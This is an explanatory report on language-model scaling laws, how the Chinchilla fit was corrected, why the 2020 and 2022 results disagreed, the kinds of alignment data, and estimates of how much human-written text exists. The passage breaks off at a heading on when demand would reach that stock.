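# How data size governs language model training, and what that means for the cost of alignment data

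## What is being estimated, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the text that could come next in a sequence. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of text it trains on, or the amount of arithmetic used in training. They are useful because a developer can usually afford to train a large model only once, and so needs good estimates beforehand (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, 2025).

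A model that predicts text well may still invent facts or produce abusive text. Developers try to correct this with alignment data, meaning data that shapes a model's behaviour and values. A common statement of the aim, which Ji and colleagues repeat, is to make models "helpful, honest, and harmless".

We therefore need to estimate how much general text a model needs to predict well and how much alignment data it needs to behave well. The same formula may not give both amounts.

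### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A token is the unit of text that a language model takes as input and predicts. Many common words are single tokens and rarer words break into several, so a token averages about three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages called WebText2, whose 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token.

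Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count, N, is the model's size. (Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the position of each token, because the trends came out cleaner without them.)

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not trained on. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers report the average over a large sample of such text in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2.3 nats is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely tokens every time.

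Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many again, 4N. Training on one token therefore costs about 6N operations, and training on D tokens costs

C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × (10^9) × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A machine running continuously at 10^15 operations a second would finish in about 33 hours.

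The D in that formula counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In a standard run, Kaplan and colleagues updated the parameters 250,000 times, each time using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. The model therefore processed 131 billion tokens from a dataset of under 23 billion, going through the same text nearly six times. Each pass through the dataset is called an epoch, and the tokens of distinct text in it are called unique tokens. More compute allows more epochs, but does not by itself increase the supply of unique human writing.

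### Why each gain costs more data than the last

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For large models with a limited dataset, Kaplan and colleagues fitted this one, in which D is the size of the dataset without counting repeats:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as data grows. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.095), or about 0.94, which is a reduction of about 6%. Another 6% reduction requires another doubling, which adds twice as much text as the previous one. Reducing the loss by equal amounts in nats requires multiplying the data by a larger factor each time. The table applies the formula in steps of about 0.69 nats, each of which halves the number of equally likely tokens in the guessing comparison.

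| Size of dataset (tokens) | Predicted loss (nats per token) | Same as guessing among | Multiple of the previous dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.50 | 33 tokens | |
| 1 billion | 2.82 | 17 tokens | 10 |
| 19 billion | 2.13 | 8 tokens | 19 |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.44 | 4 tokens | 61 |

The last row needs some caution because 1.2 trillion tokens is far outside the range Kaplan and colleagues measured, which was 22 million to 23 billion. They also say that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They warn that the constant 5.4 × 10^13 depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning, so the shape of the curve matters more here than the exact loss values.

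A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between a bigger model and more text. The compute-optimal division is the one that gives the lowest loss. Training on more text than that is called overtraining, and developers often do it on purpose because it yields a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a bigger model, whereas the later Chinchilla study recommended using much more of it for text.

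### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict general text. This produces a base model, which does little except continue whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and his dates in office in two sentences, then stopped.

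The difference comes from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a pretrained model how to behave and do tasks. Post-training begins with a model that has already learned a great deal, and it has historically been a small part of the total cost. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours it used to pretrain the base model. He adds that developers have since raised that share a good deal.

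Not all post-training data is alignment data. Much of R1's reinforcement learning used reasoning problems whose answers a program could check, and a model's accuracy at algebra is weak evidence of whether it flatters its users. Developers also use some alignment data during pretraining.

### The kinds of alignment data

Suppose that a user describes a white mushroom growing in the garden and asks whether it is safe to eat.

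A demonstration pairs that question with a reply for the model to imitate: "I can't identify a mushroom safely from a description, and some deadly ones are white. Please don't eat it. A local fungus group could look at it for you." Training on demonstrations uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but developers calculate it only on the reply, so that is what the model learns to produce.

A preference comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeller judged better. One response might be "That sounds like a field mushroom, enjoy!" and the other "I'm not certain, so I'd leave it alone." The labeller marks the cautious one as better, and that label is the only new information. Lambert notes that the preferred response only has to be better than the other, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both are wrong. Comparisons are popular largely because it is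 much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one.

Developers can also write a principle, such as "Prefer the reply that is less likely to lead someone into physical danger," and have a model apply it. The model reads the two mushroom replies, picks the cautious one, and can then do the same for a hundred thousand other pairs. Comparisons or grades that a model gives in place of a person are called AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model also uses such principles to criticise and rewrite replies, so people may contribute no more than a page of rules.

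Finally, some documents describe intended conduct without being conversations. An invented magazine article might follow an AI assistant at a garden centre that customers ask about mushrooms every autumn, and that explains each time why a description isn't enough. There is some evidence that documents like this can teach conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that raising the share of pretraining text that portrays AI systems favourably improved models' scores on alignment tests, and that the effect still showed after training on demonstrations and preferences.

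People can make any of this material, and increasingly models can too. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, rewritten or labelled.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with a model that has already learned from demonstrations to answer questions. Developers first collect labellers' comparisons of replies and use them to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with its output changed to a single score for each reply. The standard method assumes that the probability of a labeller preferring reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the gap between their scores, r1 and r2, and equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2)). Equal scores give reply 1 an even chance, a lead of one point gives it a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers'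 choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps prevent training from raising the score while making the replies worse in other ways.

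The score is only a proxy for the judgement behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that comparisons leave the score underdetermined in areas the data does not cover. A reward model trained on a million comparisons about mushrooms would learn very little about legal advice. The same work notes that labels can come from ordinary annotators, experts, AI feedback or automatic checkers, and that the choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. The number of comparisons alone is therefore a poor measure of how much alignment data a developer has, although it is the measure developers most often publish.

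### The chain of reasoning, and the gap in it

Worries about training data usually follow a chain of four steps:

1. A model's performance depends on how much data it trains on.
2. Human data is finite (in the case of general text) or costly (in the case of alignment data).
3. Developers therefore turn to AI-generated data.
4. Generated data may lack the quality and variety of human data, and models that train on it may be worse as a result.

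Ji and colleagues describe most of this chain for alignment data. They say that the size and quality of human annotation are often a bottleneck, and that model-generated data is a promising way to get around it. But they warn that text from language models varies less than human text and contains fewer rare or extreme outputs. The severe form of this problem is called model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose accuracy and variety.

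It is possible to accept some of these steps and reject others. Lambert enthusiastically accepts the third, saying that the leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance, but he largely rejects the strong version of the fourth. He says collapse mostly affects models trained on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single source, and that developers can largely avoid it by filtering, removing duplicates, using output from several models and mixing in human data.

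The first step has a different weakness, which is easy to miss because the step looks like the best established of the four. Kaplan and colleagues have strong evidence for it, but their evidence concerns the loss on general text during pretraining, not how much alignment data a model needs. If we put 100,000 into the formula above, we get a loss of about 6.8 nats, which is a very rough forecast for a model trained on only 100,000 tokens of web text. It has no bearing on what 100,000 preference comparisons would do for a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

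Besides the difference in units, pretraining starts from random parameters, while most alignment data goes into a model that has already learned the language and much of what people have written in it. Loss on general text also doesn't measure conduct. The base model that rambled about gambling law and plant varieties predicted text very well. A small amount of alignment data may be enough, behaviour may keep improving as the data grows, or the answer may differ between politeness and honesty. The pretraining laws are compatible with all of these possibilities, so the estimate of how much alignment data is enough has to rest on the separate curves researchers have fitted for preference data and on what developers have used.

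We estimate pretraining data first because its measurements are firmer. We start with how much text a model of a given size needs and how much of it human writing can supply. If there is a shortfall, we examine what happens when AI-generated text fills it, and how a developer can check that text for errors and lost diversity. We then estimate alignment data separately, decide whether people or models should produce each kind, and work out what each option costs. Finally, we use both sets of estimates to ask whether a shortage of general text implies anything about the supply of alignment data.

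## Calculating how much text a model needs

Most of the arithmetic for pretraining data comes from two studies. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted the first widely used scaling laws in 2020, and a group at DeepMind fitted a different set in 2022. Under the first set, a developer whose compute budget grows a thousandfold should use about 6.5 times as much text, compared with about 32 times as much under the second. Later work has largely settled the matter in favour of the second set, though it also found an error in one of the DeepMind formulas. Once that error is corrected, a few lines of algebra show how much text a model of a given size should have.

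### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages from links that Reddit users had upvoted. To isolate the effect of data, they trained a single model design of roughly 700 million parameters on subsets of the collection. They stopped each run once the loss on unseen text stopped falling. Those runs gave the power law for data described earlier, with its exponent of 0.095.

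That law only holds when the model is big enough for data to be the limit. A small model runs out of capacity first, and more text then does little for it. A second formula covers both limits at once:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

The fitted values are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The data exponent is 0.103 here and 0.095 above because this fit uses runs that varied both model size and data size. When either model size N or data size D grows very large, its term vanishes and the loss depends only on the other.

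Suppose a developer has 22 billion tokens and enlarges a model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The formula predicts that the loss will fall from 2.77 to 2.37 nats, which is a large gain. With 220 million tokens, the same enlargement lowers the loss only from 3.28 to 3.22 nats, because when text is this scarce the data term makes up most of the sum inside the brackets.

### Two rules for data that answer different questions

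Kaplan and colleagues drew two rules about data from these fits, and it is easy to mix them up.

One concerns overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. To keep overfitting negligible while training a model until it stops improving, they estimated that a developer needs at least

D ≈ 5,000 × N^0.74

tokens. For a model of 1 billion parameters this comes to about 23 billion tokens, or roughly all of WebText2. A model eight times as large needs about five times as much text.

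The other rule starts from a fixed compute budget, C, instead of a model size. The best use of that budget scales data as D ∝ C^0.27 and model size as N ∝ C^0.73. Larger models learned more from each token in these experiments, so Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the most compute-efficient way to reach a low loss was to train a very large model and stop well before it had learned all it could.

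If compute rises a thousandfold, the second rule makes the model about 155 times larger and the training text only 6.5 times larger. Training that larger model until it stopped improving, without overfitting, would require the text to grow about 42-fold under the first rule, D ∝ N^0.74. The two rules are consistent because the compute-optimal run ends long before the model stops improving. Using the first rule to decide how to spend compute would therefore give the wrong answer.

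The compute rule influenced the training of several large models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

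### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied the same question with larger models. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and amount of text.

Their first method was to train each model size for four different lengths of time and record which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. A power law fitted to those lowest-loss runs gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

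For the second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes on each. A model too small for its budget wastes compute on text it lacks the capacity to learn from, and one too large is trained on too little text, so a plot of loss against size forms a valley. They took the bottom of each valley as the best size for that budget. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

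The third method was to fit one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always tell which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Fitting the formula gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

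All three estimates imply that a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and the dataset in roughly equal proportion. The first two also give a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, the big models of 2020 to 2022 were far too large for the amount of text they trained on.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the claim on a full-sized model. They trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but gave it 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Chinchilla did worse on only four of 62 tasks. Chinchilla also predicted text better in all 19 categories of the Pile, a public test collection. Hoffmann and colleagues warn, however, that Chinchilla was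 trained on four times as much text, so its training data is more likely to include some of the test passages.

The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer and a newer training algorithm, which improved results by itself in smaller trials. It also covers only one pair of large models, but a smaller head-to-head test supports the same conclusion. With 10^21 operations of computation, the best model size is about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 law and about 2.9 billion under the 2022 law. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

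### An error in the third method

The third method is the most useful because it gives a loss for any combination of model size and amount of text, not only the best one. However, the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for it were wrong. With those constants, the formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while their other two methods recommend about 20, the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

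Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the problem. They work at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The original losses had never come out as a table, so they recovered them from a chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs. They set aside five outliers that had trained on very little text for their size and refitted the formula to the rest:

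L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Two faults explained the gap. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The larger fault was in the optimizer, the program that searches for the best-fitting constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had given it the average error across runs instead of the sum, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. They later confirmed this.

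The same fault made the published range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. Researchers usually estimate such a range by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the exponent varies. Here the optimizer stopped almost where it started every time, so the exponent barely varied. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives an exponent of 0.51 with a standard error of about 0.02, which agrees with the first two methods.

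Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, largely remove the objection that reading colours off a chart is a crude way to recover data. The chart is a vector graphic, so the file stores each marker's coordinates as numbers, and they wrote software to decode those numbers directly. From 115 of the original runs, they got an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one. Their work confirms that the correction comes from the data, not the digitizing. It can't add evidence about language models in general, because both reanalyses use the same DeepMind runs.

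The table shows how much the correction changes the estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues published the first three columns of estimates, and the last column uses the refitted constants.

| Parameters | Method 1 (tokens) | Method 2 (tokens) | Method 3 as published (tokens) | Method 3 refitted (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 27 billion | 23 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion | 203 billion |
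| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12 trillion | 3.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion | 16 trillion |

For a model of a trillion parameters, the faulty fit asks for nearly six times as much text as the corrected one. Even the sound estimates differ by more than half at that size, so the figures in the bottom row are only good for orders of magnitude. (The 2022 paper isn't entirely consistent with itself either. Its text gives 4.2 trillion tokens for a 175-billion-parameter model, where its table has 3.7 trillion.)

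### Deriving the best split

The corrected formula makes it possible to derive the 20-to-1 ratio instead of taking it on trust. The aim is to make A/N^α + B/D^β as small as possible when compute is fixed. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, which must equal C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves one unknown:

A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

The first part falls as the model grows and the second part rises, because a larger model leaves less compute for text. The sum is lowest where the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and tidying up gives

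α × (A / N^α) = β × (B / D^β)

The loss from limited model size and the loss from limited data should be in the ratio β to α. In the refit, α and β are nearly equal (0.348 and 0.366), so the two losses should be too. If one is much bigger than the other, the developer has divided compute poorly between model size and data.

Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

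With the refitted constants, G is about 0.12, and the exponents are 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens. For a budget of 5.88 × 10^23 operations, the value of 6ND for Chinchilla, the optimal model has about 73 billion parameters and trains on 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's actual figures were very close to these.

The ratio falls from about 23 tokens per parameter at 10^20 operations to about 16 at 10^26 because the two exponents differ slightly. "Twenty to one" is a round number for the range in between.

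### Gopher and Chinchilla in the formula

Putting both models into the refitted formula shows where Gopher lost out.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted total (nats per token) | 2.00 | 1.97 |

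Gopher's limited data added more than two and a half times as much to its loss as its limited size did. For Chinchilla, the two amounts are almost equal, as the condition above requires. DeepMind made Chinchilla smaller than Gopher, which raised the loss by 0.031 nats, and trained it on more text, which lowered the loss by 0.057 nats.

No model can eliminate most of the total loss of 2.00 nats. The part that training can reduce fell from 0.182 to 0.157, so the net gain of 0.026 nats is a reduction of about 14%. Getting the same gain from size alone would have been very expensive. If DeepMind had stayed at 300 billion tokens, the formula implies that it would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla, nearly eight times Gopher's size.

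The 2020 law has no floor, so each doubling of the data takes 6% off the whole loss, however low it already is. In the refit, each doubling takes about 22% off the data term only and leaves the floor of 1.817 unchanged. Training Chinchilla on 2.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, at the same model size, would lower the loss by about 0.017 nats, less than 1% of the total. The loss values in the two formulas are not directly comparable, because the studies used different text and tokenizers, but the formulas still differ in shape.

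The laws' recommendations also diverge further as compute budgets grow. Suppose a developer trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, then gets a thousand times as much compute. Under the 2020 exponents, the developer would next train a model of about 155 billion parameters on 130 billion tokens. Under equal scaling, both quantities would grow by the square root of 1,000, or about 32 times, giving a model of 32 billion parameters trained on 630 billion tokens. The two runs use the same compute, but the second needs nearly five times as much text.

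### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the 2020 result was biased towards larger models partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which is the size of the correction that training makes to the parameters at each step. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run (the warm-up) and lower it towards the end (the decay), and a model's loss drops noticeably during the decay. Kaplan and colleagues had set their schedule for runs of about 131 billion tokens. They estimated what a shorter run would have achieved by reading off the loss partway through one of these runs, when the decay had hardly begun. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule set for their length. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own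 had more than 500 million.

The argument about decay is mostly wrong as an explanation of the disagreement, though it is plausible. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then changed one thing at a time until they reached the 2022 result. They used two collections of web text, 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent a in N ∝ C^a after each change.

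| Training and counting method | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also count the compute in the model's last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 | 0.52 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for the number of tokens processed per step. Porian and colleagues applied the same adjustment to their own reproduction and got 0.72.)

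The first correction is to count the compute used by the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer accounts for a large part of a small model's compute. Leaving it out understated the total by around 10% for the larger models in the set and 90% for the smallest.

In 2020 the warm-up lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. Many small models would have reached their best stopping point before the warm-up ended, so they had to train on more text than they should have needed. This made the amount of text a model needs seem to grow more slowly with model size.

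The final correction mostly concerns the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between parameter updates. With the 2020 batch of about half a million tokens, the best run for a small model lasted only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose a suitable batch size and learning rate for each model size and held the learning rate constant after the warm-up. They still recovered equal scaling, so it doesn't depend on learning rate decay. Decay has little effect on which model size is best, but it lowered the loss considerably, including at large scales, so developers have good reason to use it.

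Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. The 2020 study left the embedding parameters, which encode the vocabulary, out of both N and C. By their estimate, these are about half of all parameters in a model with 10 million others, but under 5% in a model with a billion others. As small models grow, the count without embeddings therefore rises proportionally faster than the true count. Assuming the 2022 formula was correct, they simulated its predictions for models in the 2020 size range, leaving out the embeddings. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 study. When they trained five models of under 5 million parameters, they got 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without.

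The two groups weigh the same kind of cause differently. Porian and colleagues trained much larger models and corrected the faults step by step, so their explanation is the better guide to how much each fault contributed. Pearce and Song's simulation shows that miscounting in small models could have produced most of the gap by itself. They also tried several decay schedules and found only a marginal effect, so the two groups agree that decay was not the main cause. Neither explanation is a reason to go back to the 2020 exponents for large models.

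Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following the 2020 law if the 2022 law is true. The waste is small at the scales that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and it grows with the compute budget. At 2023 compute levels, switching to the 2022 law would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. This is a calculation, not a historical finding, because for many models only the developer knows which law it followed.

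### How far to trust the formula

Evidence for the best split now comes from several methods and datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on another collection of web text and on computer code, and got parameter exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. Researchers agree less about the ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues note that a DeepSeek team found the best ratio was lower when the training text was higher quality.

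Predictions of the loss itself are less reliable, especially for models much larger than any in the fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five-constant formula in the usual way to four published sets of scaling data, including the runs that Epoch AI had recovered from the DeepMind chart. They then looked for other sets of constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, holding the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. At that point, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss, depending on the dataset.

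Some of that spread comes from the standard search, which often misses the best fit. A more careful search narrows the spread but doesn't always eliminate it. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. The individual constants in the refit are also poorly determined. The estimate of B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, because a higher B and a higher β can largely offset each other within the range of the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei assumed the 20-to-1 ratio and did not test it. Their result is a reason to trust the formula for comparing ways to use a compute budget near the range of the experiments, as with Gopher and Chinchilla, but to be wary of using it to forecast the loss of a model hundreds of times larger.

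*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress on explaining why the data exponent has the value it does. It starts from the idea that a model with more training text can use words further back. The statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, roughly as n^−β. (This β and the γ below are properties of the text and are unrelated to the constants above.) With little data, a weak link is indistinguishable from chance. Chance fluctuations shrink as 1/√D, so the furthest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). Using words further back makes the next token less uncertain, and the gap between this uncertainty and its floor shrinks as n^−γ. Together, these relations imply that the reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

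Both β and γ come from the text, so the theory can predict the exponent without fitting it to the losses. The prediction agreed well with the measured loss curves of small models on Wikipedia articles and on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The theory covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance, and these datasets are small by current standards. If the theory holds up, how much extra text helps depends on the kind of text, and an exponent from one collection may not apply exactly to another.

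### Why developers train past 20 tokens per parameter

The 20-to-1 ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget, but developers can have reasons to train a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than would be optimal because their hardware is limited. Hoffmann and colleagues added that a smaller model is cheaper to run and to adapt after training. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations for each token it reads or produces, so running a popular model can easily take more computation than training it.

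The refitted formula can show roughly how a developer can trade model size for training data. Suppose a developer wants Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 from a model half the size, with 35 billion parameters. The loss from limited size rises to 0.104, so the loss from limited data has to fall to 0.053. That takes about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training takes 7.7 × 10^23 operations instead of 5.9 × 10^23, about 30% more, but every token that users send or receive takes 7 × 10^10 fewer operations. The savings offset the extra training computation after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A service that handled 10 billion tokens a day would reach that point in a little over eight months.

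A smaller model needs more text and compute to match Chinchilla's loss, and the amounts rise quickly as the model shrinks. By the formula, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size needs about 29 trillion tokens and five times the training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text is enough, because the loss from limited size alone exceeds Chinchilla's combined loss from limited size and limited text. The longest runs used to fit the formula had 500 billion tokens, far fewer than these estimates, so the exact values are unreliable. The general pattern follows from the formula's separate term for model size, which more text cannot reduce.

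Because of overtraining, 20 tokens per parameter is a poor guide to how much text developers will want. In the half-size example, the developer uses 2.6 times as much text as Chinchilla to get a model that predicts no better. The more people use a model, the more money the developer saves by making it smaller and training it on more text, so commercial success tends to increase the demand for data even if models don't get bigger.

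### Lower loss and better behaviour

Comparing Gopher and Chinchilla also helps test whether lower loss improves a model's behaviour. The two models had similar designs, drew on nearly the same sources of text and used about the same amount of compute in training, but Chinchilla had a clearly lower loss. If lower loss improved behaviour, Chinchilla should have behaved better in every respect.

Chinchilla's text was no less toxic than Gopher's. Hoffmann and colleagues had each model write 25,000 passages without a prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The average score was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, and the 95th-percentile scores were 0.230 and 0.238. They called the difference negligible and concluded that toxicity in unprompted text is largely independent of the model's loss.

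If a forum thread is full of insults, the model gets a lower loss by giving a high probability to another insult. Better prediction makes a model better at matching the tone of the text it continues, whether polite or abusive, and nothing in the formula favours either.

Chinchilla answered more truthfully than Gopher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into repeating common misconceptions. It got 43.6% right without any worked examples, compared with 29.5% for Gopher. Chinchilla also did better on a test of identifying which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, regardless of gender stereotypes. Accuracy improved for every pronoun group, but it rose by 8.3 percentage points for female pronouns and only 3.2 for male ones. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four MMLU subjects, including moral scenarios.

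Better pretraining therefore improved behavior that depends on knowledge or on understanding sentences, but had no measurable effect on behavior that depends on which of several plausible continuations the model should prefer.

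## Estimating how far human-written text will stretch

At the compute-optimal ratio, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. The supply depends on how much text people have written, what share of it is worth training on, and how much a model gains from training on the same text again. Multiplying these together gives the effective stock, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as all the good text plus its repeats.

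The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers corrected the DeepMind formula. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval).

### How Epoch AI estimated the stock

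The calculation is in the full paper, an update of a forecast that Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published in 2022. They used Google's index as a guide to the size of the indexed web, the part of the web that search engines can find, and estimated that it holds 250 billion pages. Pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contain about 7,000 bytes of plain text on average, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

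250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Villalobos and colleagues therefore gave each input a range and simulated the result. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to help a model. Studies of filtering disagree about how much to discard, and one got its best results by keeping only a tenth of the original crawl. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10% to 40% of web text is usable after duplicates are removed. They also accounted for repeated passes over the same data, which earlier experiments suggested could multiply a dataset's value by at most 3 to 15. They lowered the top of that range to 5 because reaching 15 would take a very inefficient number of passes.

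A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and tripling or quadrupling that to account for reuse gives 300 trillion to 400 trillion. The headline figure of 300 trillion therefore already includes repetition of about 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text, and multiplying it by the number of epochs counts reuse twice.

As a check, they estimated the stock from the number of people online. Internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and the total over the years comes to about 3,100 trillion. That total is an upper bound because it includes closed platforms and other pages that search engines can't reach.

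### When demand would reach the stock

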